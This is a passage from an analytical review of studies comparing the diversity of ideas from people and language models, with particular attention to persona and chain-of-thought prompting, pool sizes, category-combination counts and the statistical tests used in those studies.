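But the main count uses triples, and two triples match only if all three labels do. If disagreements on the three dimensions were independent, the two models would give the same triple to only about 45 per cent of ideas ($0.769^3$). The true figure is probably higher, since vague ideas are likely to be hard to label on every dimension. Mislabelling also tends to inflate counts, because an error can create a combination that no idea really has.

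The choice of sorting model changed the human count by 8 per cent, from 208 to 224. The combined prompts' lead was larger, at 25 to 32 per cent in every pairing of a writing model and a sorting model.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence about errors that both make. Ideas from people are often a few words long, while a model tends to spell out whom a product motivates and how. Both sorting models might find a clear psychological need in a model's idea but label a person's idea "None/Functional Only." People would then be credited with too few combinations, however well the two sorters agreed. Having people label a few hundred ideas without knowing who wrote them would test this, but Deng and colleagues report agreement only between models.

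### Why pool sizes must match

A pool's count of combinations can only grow as the pool grows, so a larger pool has an advantage even if its writers are no more varied. A fair comparison therefore uses pools of equal size. With 99 people or sessions in each pool, GPT-4o with the combined prompts has 264 combinations and the human pool has 208, a lead of 27 per cent. With 83 in each, the counts are 240 and 196, a lead of 22 per cent. Comparing 99 sessions with 83 people would have given a lead of 35 per cent.

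The share of unique concepts falls as the pool grows, because each new idea has more earlier ones to resemble. For default GPT-4o, it is 86.4 per cent in pools of 100 ideas and 47.8 per cent in the pool of 990. For people, it barely changes, from 99.3 to 98.8 per cent. With the same participants, a study with 100 ideas per side would therefore find a gap of about 13 percentage points, and one with 990 would find a gap of 51. Mean distance and mean similarity do not change with pool size in this way, so they are worth reporting alongside counts.

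Comparing pools of equal size is the right way to test whether a model session is as good a source of variety as a person. It is a poor guide for a manager, who can get a thousand ideas from a model for less than the price of a few from people. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore also measured coverage, which is how much of one pool's range of ideas another pool also reaches. For each of 200 student ideas, they found the closest idea in a growing pool from GPT-4o.

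| GPT-4o ideas in the pool | Mean distance from a student's idea to the nearest model idea | Distance for the hardest student idea to match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.546 | 0.762 |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 0.711 |

Generating ten times as many ideas brought the model's pool about 12 per cent closer to the students' pool. It was still getting closer at 1,000 ideas, but slowly, and more slowly for the hardest idea. The distances would be easier to interpret with a human comparison, such as how close a second class of students would come to the first.

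Coverage also leaves out ideas that no student had, so a model can approach people on this measure but never surpass them. It counts every missed idea against the model, though the ideas that GPT-4 missed were less wanted on average. A student's idea scored about 2.9 percentage points lower on purchase intent for each additional 0.1 of distance from the nearest GPT-4 idea.

### What the significance tests measure

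Most of the p-values that Deng and colleagues report for whole pools come from t-tests on their 100 random draws of ten participants. Because all the draws come from the same 99 people, the tests show how precisely the researchers know the average for those people, but give little evidence about what another 99 people would produce.

With gpt-5.6-sol, ordinary personas gave slightly more combinations than creative ones in groups of ten (53.3 against 50.7), and a t-test on the draws gave p < 0.001. For the full pools, where the gap was 198 against 172, Deng and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles whole sessions between the two conditions many times and counts how often chance produces a gap at least as large. This gave p = 0.07. The pools differ in size, so the two tests do not address quite the same question, but the contrast is a reason for caution about the many tiny p-values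 elsewhere in the paper.

A cautious estimate of the real uncertainty is easy to make. The human groups of ten averaged 59.2 combinations, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between groups. The published standard error is 0.45, which is 4.5 divided by the square root of 100 draws. But 99 people make up only about ten groups that don't overlap, so the average can be trusted to within about

$$\frac{4.52}{\sqrt{9.9}} \approx 1.4$$

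That is three times the published figure, though it is an upper limit because overlapping groups add some information. The sessions with combined prompts vary about as much, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.

For groups of ten, the combined prompts led people by 5.7 combinations on GPT-4o, 3.5 on the Gemini model and 8.9 on gpt-5.6-sol. If the newer models' sessions vary as much as GPT-4o's, only the leads on the two OpenAI models are well beyond chance. The researchers already have the data to settle this with a permutation test on the full pools that treats each person and each session as a unit.

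### Which people

Even a perfect test's results would apply only to the population its participants came from, and nobody has tested the combined prompts against a group as mixed as Dong and Yakura's writers.

Researchers also choose how to screen online workers. Deng and colleagues excluded workers based on time spent on other screens to guard against hidden chatbot use, but that problem may be small. Terwiesch and colleagues cite audits that put AI contamination on Prolific at about 4 per cent, and possibly below 1 per cent. The rule also removes anyone who looked something up, as people inventing a real product would. It is unclear whether this makes the remaining pool more or less varied.

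Another question is how much help the people should get. Deng and colleagues deserve credit for giving people the chain-of-thought steps, which earlier studies had given only to models. People ended up with 184 combinations with the steps and 196 without them. But the model had to make its ideas more distinct from one another, while people had to make each idea as different as possible from its first version. Someone can follow that instruction by swapping one common idea for another, so the result is weak evidence that people can't benefit from the method.

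Motivation also affects how well people perform. Workers who write ten fitness ideas for a small payment may stop at the obvious ones. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* by placing their tasks in the entrance assessment for a master's programme in China, where the 467 applicants had a strong incentive to try. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can’t handle creative tasks* (2024) presents this as a way to measure people at their best.

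### A model's output as a number of people

Sun and colleagues also proposed an unusual measure of a model's output, the number of people it could stand in for. The applicants and five models did 13 tasks in Chinese, such as keeping warm on a desert island, improving a bicycle, and writing an advert for a robot that keeps old people company. Five trained judges rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

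For 11 of the tasks, the researchers mixed ten answers from one model with the answers of $N$ randomly chosen people. They raised $N$ until the people and the model each supplied five of the ten best-rated answers. That value of $N$, averaged over 1,000 random choices of people and several sets of model answers, is the model's human equivalent. It was 10 people for GPT-4 and Claude, 9 for two Chinese models and 8 for GPT-3.5.

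"One model equals ten people" means only that one answer from GPT-4 was worth about one person's, because the test compared ten model answers with ten human ones. The top ten of those twenty is the better half of the pool, so a test of this size rewards solid answers more than outstanding ones.

Models did less well in larger pools. Beyond the first ten answers, a model needed about two more answers to match each additional person. The rate was 0.8 answers per person in problem solving, 1.9 in brainstorming and about 7 in creative writing. When the researchers pooled all the human and model answers, with up to 50 from each of the five models, people supplied two thirds of the top ten. David Stillwell and his co-authors conclude that a model can compete with a small group but probably not with thousands of people working on the same problem, as in science.

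This measure doesn't account for variety. Ten nearly identical answers that the judges like all count towards the top ten, although a firm could use only one of them. That was a real risk here, since GPT's adverts at a temperature of 0 were all the same. Sun and colleagues also measured text similarity and found that people's answers were less alike than the models' in every task. So in the same data, a model matches ten people on highly rated answers but falls short of people on collective diversity.

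### People working together

The people in all these groups worked alone, and researchers pooled their ideas afterwards. Psychologists call these nominal groups. Decades of experiments, which Sun and colleagues cite, show that nominal groups produce more and better ideas than groups who talk. On that evidence, nominal groups are a harder benchmark for a model, even though most real brainstorming happens in conversation. A model that beats a team that talks might not beat the same people working separately.

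In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared teams of three or six model agents with 114 human teams of the same sizes on six problems, such as plastic waste and staff turnover. Human raters rated each idea's novelty and usefulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score.

| Average rating | Model teams | Human teams |
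|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| Novelty | 0.532 | 0.309 |
| Usefulness | 0.583 | 0.569 |

The models' advantage is large, about one and a half standard deviations. It extends to the best ideas, where the top 5 per cent averaged 0.53 for model teams and 0.37 for human teams. Single models also beat the human teams, scoring between 0.25 and 0.31. This is strong evidence that models produce higher-rated ideas than people in a meeting. But Hu and colleagues rated ideas one at a time, and a thousand ideas can each seem novel to a rater while resembling each other. Their study also tracks how widely each conversation ranges, though this is closer to measuring diversity within a session than across a whole pool of ideas.

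Where researchers have compared working pairs, two people produced more varied work than a person and a chatbot. In an interview with McAuliffe (2026) in *Q&A*, Clin Lai and Roger Beaty describe a study they ran with two colleagues at Penn State University. It compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of a person and a chatbot. The partners took turns thinking of new uses for everyday objects and writing stories.

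Pairs that included a chatbot produced more uses per object than human pairs, about 12 against 10, and at first their ideas also looked more original. But the chatbot's ideas were about 13 words long and people's about three, and the advantage in originality disappeared when the researchers accounted for length. Human pairs had more varied ideas, and the difference grew as the session went on. People who worked with another person also had more varied ideas of their own than people who worked with the chatbot. Lai suspects that people were less engaged when their partner was an AI.

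The study does not test whether a model alone can surpass a human group, because every pair included at least one person. As far as Lai and Beaty describe it, the study also did not give the chatbot a different persona in each pair, so it is not evidence against the combined prompts. It does matter for the benchmark, because if a chatbot makes its human partner's ideas less varied, a human group whose members use chatbots without saying so is easier to surpass than one whose members don't. It would then be hard to recruit another benchmark group like the 50 MBA students of 2021.

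## Whether the gain is a wider range of ideas or a general improvement

A model could produce more category combinations than people do for either of two reasons. The prompts may lead it to kinds of product that a group of people would not think of. Or the prompts may be a good working method that would help any person or model, but that only the model used properly. GPT-4o's lead of 240 combinations to 196 is consistent with both explanations.

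Other evidence can distinguish these two explanations. If the prompts lead the model to new kinds of ideas, people who follow the same steps should not match its diversity, and the two pools should overlap little. If the prompts are a good working method, people who follow them should gain about as much as the model did, and most of the model's ideas should be ones that a larger or more diligent group of people would also have had. Either explanation could be true whether or not the extra ideas are good.

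### People who followed the same steps

Deng and colleagues had 83 people follow a human version of the chain-of-thought steps. Each person typed ten short summaries on one survey page. The next page showed those summaries in editable boxes, where the person turned them into final ideas of at least 75 characters.

The steps did not widen the pool (184 combinations with them, 196 without), and the slopes were almost the same (1.035 with the steps, 1.020 without). In the February figures, random groups of ten people covered 59.8 combinations with the steps and 59.7 without. A generous margin of error is about 4 combinations either way, so people may have gained a little, but much less than the model, whose groups of ten sessions went from 39.2 to 55.5 without personas and from 57.0 to 65.4 with them.

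At face value, this is evidence against the idea that the prompts work for anyone who uses them. Deng and colleagues suggest that people cannot talk themselves out of a line of thought, and compare this to the experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear thought of it more. A simpler explanation may be that rethinking ten ideas is tiring and people's pay doesn't depend on it, whereas a model follows the tenth instruction as readily as the first.

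The two sides also had different instructions, though the survey page in Deng and colleagues' appendix is closer to the model's prompt than their summary suggests. Participants had to look over the whole set and make their ideas more distinct and creative, not just different from their first versions. But they could also keep an idea that already felt unique and just add detail, which gave bored participants an incentive to decide that their ideas were unique. The model's prompt didn't allow this, because its ideas had to become bolder and no two could be the same. One sample entry on the survey page is "pickleball", a sport rather than a product, and padding it to 75 characters would satisfy the survey without adding anything to the pool.

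No one gave people personas either. Deng and colleagues' theory implies that personas should do little for a human group, because its members already start from different places. Personas might even make the group's ideas more alike, if everyone told to think like an ink chemist falls back on the same stereotype. If personas did help people, that would suggest that they work partly as a creative exercise, and not only by making up for the lack of differences between a model's sessions.

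People can benefit from the right prompt. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans* (2026) describes an experiment on cross-domain mapping, which means borrowing from an unrelated field. People's ideas averaged 2.93 for originality with this prompt, against 2.57 when they started from users' needs. The models' ideas still rated higher for originality, usefulness and being worth investment, while people's rated higher for feasibility.

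Originality ratings score each idea separately, so they don't show whether the human pool became more varied. Still, the contrast with the fitness study makes sense, because borrowing from another field gives people new material, while in the revision step they only do more with what they have already written. A fairer test of whether the prompts help anyone would give people something new to think about as well.

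### Revising a list or writing it in one go

The chain-of-thought prompt in Deng and colleagues' main test lists several steps, starting with writing ten short titles. It ends by telling the model to return only the finished ideas. GPT-4o does not write hidden drafts before it answers, so if it followed that last instruction, it never wrote the titles or revised anything.

The usual explanation, that drafting short titles reduces fixation on early ideas, can't account for GPT-4o's gain if it never wrote the titles out. It was, however, told before it began writing to make its ten ideas bold and different, and it could write all ten in one reply. The newer models that Deng and colleagues tested may have drafted privately, so the usual explanation could still hold for them.

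People, by contrast, wrote a draft and then revised it. The closest match is the variant in which GPT-4o revised the ten ideas already written one by one in each session.

| Category combinations in 830 ideas | Ideas written one by one, no revision | Written draft, then revised | Ten ideas at once, told in advance to make them bold and different |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 | not tested |
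| Default GPT-4o | 85 | 103 | 152 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 190 | 203 | 240 |

GPT-4o gained only about a quarter as much from revising a written draft as from the main prompt. The default model gained 18 combinations instead of 67, and the persona sessions gained 13 instead of 50.

With personas, even the smaller gain is doubtful. Random groups of ten sessions averaged 57.4 combinations before revision and 57.6 after, while groups of ten people averaged 59.2. The slope rose from 0.875 to 0.930, a change that chance could easily produce. In the full pools, the revised ideas cover only seven more combinations than people's ideas. That is a small margin for this measure, since the count for the pool from people who followed the steps was 193 in the February version of the paper and 184 in the revised version.

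When people and persona sessions followed roughly the same procedure, writing ten ideas and then revising them, neither gained much. Most of the model's advantage comes from a procedure that no person followed. This seriously weakens the claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps models and not people, because the experiment didn't give both the same help.

The cause of the other three quarters of the gain is unclear, because the main prompt differs from one-by-one writing in several ways. Each one-by-one request was for "1 new idea for a fitness product", so "new" was the only hint that the ideas should differ. The main prompt required different ideas from the start and let the model write them as a single list, and its persona version added two steps about the persona. The revision prompt, however, required the persona sessions to stay faithful to the persona, which may have held them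 back.

Two more conditions would settle this. In one, the model would write ten ideas at once with no instruction to be bold or different, which would show how much the format contributes. In the other, people would write ten ideas on one page after being told at the start that all ten must be bold and unlike each other. If people gained as the model did, the prompt would seem to work for anyone. If they didn't, there would be much stronger support for Deng and colleagues' view that the method suits models in particular.

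### What the two pools have in common

Suppose the model's lead is real. It still matters whether the 240 combinations include the 196 that people found. The number of combinations in the two pools together is

$$196 + 240 - \text{(combinations in both)}$$

If the model found every combination that people found, the combined total is 240. If the two pools don't overlap, it is 436, a little over half of the 810 combinations the scheme allows. Deng and colleagues do not report the overlap, so the total could be anywhere in this range.

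If the total is 240, the people contributed nothing that the model didn't also supply, at least by this measure, and a firm could stop paying them. If the total is near 436, dropping either source would lose almost half of the range of ideas. The overlap also helps show whether the prompts lead the model to new kinds of ideas, since a model that searches where people don't should share few combinations with them.

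The counts show that at least 44 of GPT-4o's combinations are missing from the human pool, but a second group of people would also produce combinations that the first group missed. The first 83 people produced 196 combinations and all 99 produced 208, so the last 16 people added 12, or 0.75 each. At that rate, another 83 people would add about 60, but the rate falls as the pool grows, so the true figure is probably nearer 40 or 50. This estimate rests on only 16 people and could be well off, but it suggests that 44 new combinations are no more than a second human group might have added.

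The useful comparison is therefore between GPT-4o's overlap with the human pool and the overlap between two groups of people. On the same rough figures, two groups of 83 people would have about 140 to 150 combinations in common. If GPT-4o's pool shares that many with the human pool, or somewhat more given its larger size, then it covers the combinations people produce about as well as a second group of people would. If it shares only 80, GPT-4o tends to produce different combinations from people.

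Deng and colleagues could work this out from their existing data by comparing the model's pool with the ideas from half of the human participants, then comparing the two human halves with each other. The comparison between human halves would also serve as a baseline that accounts for labelling errors, which can put two versions of the same idea in different categories and so make any two pools look less alike than they are.

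Even a small overlap would need careful interpretation, because some of the 810 combinations are empty for good reason. For example, furniture that helps people recover from injury by expressing their identity would count as a new combination, but it would add little of value to the human pool.

The category count may also favor the kind of variety that models are good at. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares ideas from published research papers with ideas that models produced from the same background literature. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range of types, and they tended to combine a prominent technical concept with something closely related. People more often proposed a specific repair, such as replacing a fragile component or separating two mechanisms that earlier work had confused.

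If models do the same with products, they will score higher on a count of combinations of goals, needs and forms. A smart jump rope for making friends and a smart jump rope for calming down are different combinations. But a dumbbell with a better grip and a dumbbell that doesn't roll away probably count as the same combination, although they solve different problems. Deng and colleagues' result fits this, since GPT-4o led by combining categories in more ways, not by finding categories that people had missed. Extending this to product ideas in general is a guess, because the evidence for the recipe comes from research proposals.

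### How far the models' ideas lie from people's

Distances between ideas can also show whether two pools cover the same ground. In the coverage test by Terwiesch and colleagues, the average student idea was still 0.478 away from its nearest match in a pool of 1,000 GPT-4o ideas. They describe this as approaching human-level coverage.

As a cosine similarity, the number is 0.522, which looks less impressive. On a scale that is at least similar, Meincke and colleagues' mug and lamp scored 0.36, and their phone charger and binder 0.69. So the nearest of 1,000 model ideas was typically only loosely related to the student's idea. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the nearest model idea had a similarity of only 0.289, not much above the average of 0.221 between two students' ideas.

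Generating more ideas would help slowly. Going from 100 to 1,000 ideas cut the mean distance by 0.068. If each further tenfold increase did the same, GPT-4o would have to write about 12 million ideas to reach a similarity of 0.8 for the average student idea, the level at which Meincke and colleagues treated two ideas as the same. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it suggests that generating more ideas is an unpromising way to reproduce what people come up with.

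This is weaker evidence than it seems that people and GPT-4o explore different kinds of ideas. Each distance partly reflects wording, and without a second class of students, the test cannot show how far apart two human groups would be. The test also did not use the combined prompts.

Terwiesch and colleagues did try to get stranger ideas from the model. In one set of tests, 20 sessions answered as increasingly odd characters, from near-identical business students through falconers and yo-yo champions to Mars colonists and a sentient cloud. In another, the product had to meet increasingly awkward demands, from coming in more than one color to running on happiness. The table shows each pool's mean similarity minus the human students', so a lower number means a more varied pool.

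| Level | Personas | Gap | Constraints | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near-identical business students | 0.088 | Mild | 0.053 |
| 2 | Wealthy professionals | 0.048 | Practical | 0.082 |
| 3 | Varied students | 0.029 | Demanding | 0.044 |
| 4 | Unusual people | 0.037 | Extreme but possible | 0.018 |
| 5 | Outlandish or non-human | 0.055 | Impossible | 0.040 |

Odder prompts did not consistently produce more varied pools. The outlandish personas did worse than ordinary students with varied backgrounds. The best constraints were extreme but physically possible, such as requiring the product to fit inside a walnut shell. The walnut-shell pool came within 0.018 of the students, but it was the lowest of ten results, and luck probably contributed because each result is a single random draw of 100 ideas.

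Terwiesch and colleagues plotted the pools of ideas on a two-dimensional map. The eccentric prompts had moved the model's ideas away from the students' ideas, but the model's ideas clustered again in areas with few student ideas. The map reduces 512 dimensions to two, so it is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the scores. Perhaps the model produces stock whimsical ideas when prompted to be eccentric, just as it otherwise produces stock student products.

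So a prompt can lead a model to unfamiliar ideas without making its ideas more varied. If a model is prompted to write as a Mars colonist and his friends, a hundred of its ideas may be unlike anything a student would suggest but still much like one another. This could be useful to a firm that wants ideas its staff would never have had. A varied pool of ideas also need not contain unfamiliar ones.

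Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, looked for areas that models cover thinly. They compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on college admissions essays, new uses for a brick or a knife, and a problem about dealing with another person. They gave high scores to responses that were far from any common cluster of ideas or fell between clusters. Most suggested uses for a brick involve building something or weighing something down. Grinding the brick up to make dye is far from both, and a giant game of Jenga falls between them.

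People's responses scored 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations higher than the model's on this measure, depending on the task. Moon and colleagues then compared people with 66 models on the brick task, using one list of ten uses from each model. People still led by 1.5 standard deviations, even though the lists came from many models. People who worked with GPT-4 on uses for a fork also stayed closer to the common clusters than people who worked alone, by about 0.4.

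These comparisons are strong evidence that people come up with ideas that models given the same task prompts rarely produce. They are much weaker evidence about models given varied personas, which are meant to solve this problem. Each of the 66 models also gave only one list, so nobody knows how wide a range of ideas several hundred lists would have covered.

### Whether the ideas that models miss are worth having

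If the ideas that people have and models don't are mostly bad, a firm loses little by relying on the model. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, student ideas further from any GPT-4 idea had lower purchase intent, which gives this some support. The fitted line falls from 44 per cent at a distance of 0.4 to 35 per cent at 0.7.

Distance is linked to purchase intent among the students' ideas, but it accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation, so buyers must have liked plenty of the distant ideas. Raters did not find the distant ideas more novel, which is surprising if one thinks of them as wild ideas that a model tends not to produce. Some may just have been ordinary products that few people need.

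Purchase intent also tends to give niche products low scores. On the five-point scale, a product that one student in ten would definitely buy and the other nine definitely wouldn't scores 10 per cent, while a product that every student "might or might not purchase" scores 50 per cent. The first may well be the better business. One would expect a model trained on everyone's text to miss products for unusual needs, and this measure undervalues those products.

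Moon and colleagues had a more favorable view of the ideas that models miss. They scored each human response for how far it reached into areas that the model covered thinly, then related that score to nine measures of how good the response or its writer was. Five of the relationships were clearly positive, including those for essay creativity and the originality of solutions to the interpersonal problem. The other four were close to zero.

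The disagreement with Terwiesch and colleagues is real. On a scale from −1 to 1, their link between distance and purchase intent is about −0.28. Moon and colleagues found links of 0.02 with the overall quality of solutions and 0.04 with their effectiveness, and could rule out anything below −0.10 on every measure. But the studies measured different things. Distance from the usual answers is almost the definition of originality, so the two should go together. On the measures closest to usefulness, Moon and colleagues found no relationship. The essay results include small links with the writers' scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and with their later grades, but these may mostly show that able students write less predictable essays.

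The two studies suggest that the ideas models miss are, on average, about as good as other human ideas on some tasks and somewhat worse on others. But average quality is the wrong measure for someone who wants one outstanding idea. Five of the students' ideas made Terwiesch and colleagues' top 40, and it would be useful to know whether those five were similar to GPT-4's ideas.

Researchers have given less attention to whether the models' own unusual ideas are any good. Moon and colleagues found that human responses received higher creativity scores the further they were from the common clusters, with slopes of 0.45 to 0.67 in standardized units. GPT-5-mini's scores rose only slightly with distance for the essays (0.05) and the interpersonal problem (0.11), and fell for the uses of objects (−0.11). An automatic scorer made these judgments, so they are weaker evidence than readers' ratings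 would be. But if the same is true of the combined prompts, the extra combinations would be worth less than the same number from people.

Deng and colleagues did not rate the quality of any ideas, so nobody can check this on the fitness products. Quality matters because the gain from more variety could be small. Suppose every combination in a pool is an independent draw from the same normal distribution of quality. The expected best of 196 draws is then 2.74 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of 240 is 2.81. The model's lead in variety would improve the best idea by 0.07 standard deviations, or 0.7 percentage points of purchase intent if the standard deviation across ideas is 10 points. An instruction to be bolder would more than cancel that gain if it lowered average purchase intent by one point.

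For comparison, GPT-4's average idea beat the students' by 6 to 9 points in Terwiesch and colleagues' ratings. On these assumptions, a firm that uses a model for product ideas benefits far more from the quality of its typical idea than from 22 per cent more combinations. However, the assumptions favour quality over variety because they treat every combination as equally likely to succeed. In practice, a whole type of product can fail together, for example if nobody wants fitness furniture. A firm that can't tell in advance which types will fail has more reason to want a wide pool of ideas than this calculation suggests.

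## Why personas add variety in some studies and not in others

Ordinary personas alone made GPT-4o's fitness ideas as varied as people's, and they increased variety more than any other single prompt in the Wharton tests. But random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in another dataset that Terwiesch and colleagues rescored. Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2023) had collected those ideas for *The Crowdless Future?* through a contest for business ideas in the circular economy, which reuses materials instead of discarding them. Wan and Kalman (2025) found in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* that personas made story plots more varied.

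The table compares these tests. More combinations mean more variety, and so does a lower similarity.

| Study | Task | Source of the personas | Ideas per session | Model | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Fitness products | Random draws from a public collection | 10 | GPT-4o | Category combinations | 89 without personas, 208 with; people 208 |
| Deng and colleagues | Fitness products | Fitness entrepreneurs | 10 | GPT-4o | Category combinations | 89 without, 164 with; people 208 |
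| Terwiesch and colleagues | Products for students | Invented students | 100 | GPT-4o | Pairwise similarity | 0.321 without, 0.243 with; people 0.227 |
| Dong and Yakura | Metaphors | Questionnaires from 644 real writers | 1 per topic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (best of three) | Similarity to the centre | 0.56 with; people 0.41 |
| Boussioux and colleagues | Unmet needs in a circular economy | Business roles | Many, in one conversation | GPT-4 | Pairwise similarity | 0.465 without, 0.560 with; people 0.254 |
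| Boussioux and colleagues | Solutions to those needs | Business roles | Many, in one conversation | GPT-4 | Pairwise similarity | 0.562 without, 0.620 with; people 0.382 |
| Wan and Kalman | Story plots | Characters invented by ChatGPT | 30 | GPT-4o | Pairwise similarity, out of 100 | 91.0 without, 83.4 with; no human plots |

In Dong and Yakura's metaphor study, models with personas were still well behind people in variety. The study did not test the same models without personas, so the personas may have helped a great deal without closing the gap. GPT-4 did worse with a random persona than with none only in the circular-economy data.

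### What a persona can change

Suppose ten sessions write ten ideas each. The pool of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs. Each session has 45 pairs of its own, so 450 pairs lie within a session and the other 4,500 join ideas from different sessions. If $w$ is the average distance within sessions and $b$ the average distance between them, the average for the pool is

$$d = \frac{450\,w + 4500\,b}{4950} \approx 0.09\,w + 0.91\,b$$

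Suppose both distances start at 2.0 on the category scale, which runs from 0 to 3. A persona then cuts the distance within sessions, $w$, to 1.5, because each session sticks to one character's concerns, but raises the distance between sessions, $b$, to 2.4. The pool's average rises from 2.0 to 2.32. The narrowing within sessions reduces this gain by less than 0.05.

Within-session pairs are even scarcer in the actual studies, at about 5 per cent of pairs in the Wharton persona pool and 0.9 per cent in Deng and colleagues' full pools of 99 sessions. The metaphor pools have none, because each persona gave one answer per topic. Average distance therefore depends almost entirely on how far apart the sessions are, which is what personas change most. Deng and colleagues measured the spread between sessions in an embedding space as 0.241 by default, 0.318 with chain-of-thought prompting alone and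 0.635 with ordinary personas.

Sessions can also move apart without having different starting points. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the mean distance in GPT-4o's full pool from 2.05 to 2.38, and within-session pairs are too few to explain more than 0.03 of that gain. The rest came from pairs in different sessions, since lists that range more widely also overlap less. For a single dimension, such as product form, the arithmetic is simple. Let $p_{sc}$ be the share of session $s$'s ideas that fall in category $c$, and $\bar p_c$ the average of that share over all sessions. In a pool of many sessions, the chance that two random ideas fall in different categories is

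$$1-\sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2} \;=\; \underset{s}{\text{average}}\Big(1-\sum_c p_{sc}^2\Big) \;+\; \sum_c \underset{s}{\text{variance}}\,(p_{sc})$$

The first term on the right is the variety inside a typical session, and the second is how much the mix of ideas differs between sessions. For example, if every product is either an app or a piece of furniture, and 80 per cent of each default session's ideas are apps, two random ideas from the pool differ 32 per cent of the time. If half the sessions instead get a persona that suggests only apps and the other half get one that suggests only furniture, no session has any variety, but two random ideas from the pool differ half the time. Telling every session to split its ideas evenly also gives 50 per cent. A firm that collects all the lists can use either method, but someone who opens a single conversation gains only from the even split.

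Personas have their largest effect at the start of a session. In Deng and colleagues' groups of ten, default sessions had a mean distance of 1.55 for first ideas and 2.05 for all ideas, so they started with similar ideas and diverged later. With ordinary personas, as with people, the two figures were almost the same. Personas should therefore help most in studies that take one answer per session, such as Dong and Yakura's, where a model without them would probably do worst.

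### Where the variety comes from

A persona doesn't change what a model learned in training, so it isn't obvious where the extra variety comes from. Deng and colleagues drew their ordinary personas from a collection that Tao Ge and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent published in 2024. Ge and colleagues had a language model read web pages and describe someone likely to write, read or like each page. The model then described people connected with that person, such as relatives and colleagues. Some personas in Deng and colleagues' list show traces of this second step. One is "an old college bandmate of Mary", and another is a defender who has often faced "the striker", though the list never introduces Mary or the striker.

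*Polypersona* (2025), a paper on simulating survey answers, reports that Ge and colleagues' full collection has more than a billion personas and repeats their description of them as "distributed carriers of world information". *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), which compares several large persona collections, lists the public part of this one as 200,000 synthetic personas. The word "ordinary" fits these personas only loosely. Of the 99 that Deng and colleagues drew, at least nine work in computing, two are retired politicians and one is a quantum physicist. The personas are more like a sample of what people put on the web than a sample of the population.

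In one sense, these descriptions bring in information from outside the model, because most of them go back to a page that somebody wrote, and a random draw picks them without any influence from the model that will use them. But a typical description has about a dozen words and doesn't mention fitness products, so whatever GPT-4o suggests in reply has to come from its own training. This supports Deng and colleagues' view that a persona is only a cue.

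The Wharton experiments help to weigh the two views because they gave GPT-4o several kinds of random material. Student personas and design constraints both added far more variety than Shakespeare's sonnets did, and the amount of randomness doesn't explain the difference. Picking one of the 154 sonnets takes $\log_2 154 \approx 7.3$ bits of information, while picking one of 100 personas takes 6.6 and picking one of 20 constraints takes only 4.3.

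Real knowledge from people didn't add more variety than personas either. When GPT-4o solved problems taken from the students' ideas, its ideas were slightly less varied than the persona pool, even though a need that a student noticed provides far more outside information than a line about a jazz-playing music student. This suggests that GPT-4o can already produce nearly as much variety as one class of students, but doesn't do so with a default prompt.

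Terwiesch and colleagues' explanation is that random material has to relate to the task, but this fits Deng and colleagues' personas poorly, because only about nine of the 99 mention sport or exercise. One persona, a lifelong fan of the singer Tanya Chua, is about as unrelated to gym equipment as a sonnet is. The instructions may matter more. GPT-4o was given the sonnet before the usual request, with no instruction to use it, whereas the persona prompt included an instruction to generate ideas from the persona's perspective, which rules out products that don't fit that perspective.

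Something similar happened in the metaphor study. Every persona prompt already gave the writer's native language, but the similarity of GPT-4o mini's metaphors fell by a further 0.09 when the relevant personas had to write in that language and then translate. Listing a trait added less variety than making the model act on it. One could easily test this explanation by asking the model for a product inspired by each sonnet.

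If personas mainly direct a model to material it already contains, a private collection of them is less valuable than Deng and colleagues hope, because a rival firm could use different descriptions to steer the same model into the same areas.

### Story plots from ten invented characters

Wan and Kalman's personas came from a model, so they are a useful test of whether persona descriptions need material from outside the model. ChatGPT's o1-preview model suggested ways creative people differ, such as cultural background, reading tastes and thinking style. The researchers expanded these into 14 categories of traits and had the model combine randomly chosen traits into ten characters, each described in at least 100 words. They left out any taste for adventure stories because the task was to plot an adventure on another planet. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots as each character.

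Plots by the same character had a mean similarity of 87.41 out of 100, over 4,350 pairs. Plots by different characters had a mean of 82.93, over 40,500 pairs, and the mean across all pairs was about 83.4. The most distinctive character was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy and technology. When Wan and Kalman ran the prompt from Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment 30 times, the mean similarity was 90.99.

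Comparing the characters' plots with the plain ones overstates the effect of the personas. The plain plots came from GPT-4 in 30 separate runs, while each character's plots came from GPT-4o as one list, in which the model could avoid repeating itself. Even a single character's plots were more varied than the plain ones, so the newer model or the list format probably added some of the variety. The gap of about 4.5 points between same-character and different-character pairs is better evidence of the personas' effect, because the model and format were the same for both. Its tiny p-value means little, however, because the 44,850 pairs come from only 300 plots and ten characters.

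In the second phase, people wrote stories with or without access to these plots. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories were 10.7 per cent more similar when writers could see one AI plot and 8.9 per cent more similar when they could see five. In Wan and Kalman's, stories written with access to AI plots were about as varied as those written without AI, and there was some evidence that access to one plot made them more varied. The loss of variety in the original experiment therefore came at least partly from giving every writer plots from the same prompt.

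This is good evidence for using personas when people do the writing, but weaker evidence for replacing those people, because writers add variety of their own.

### Which explanations hold up

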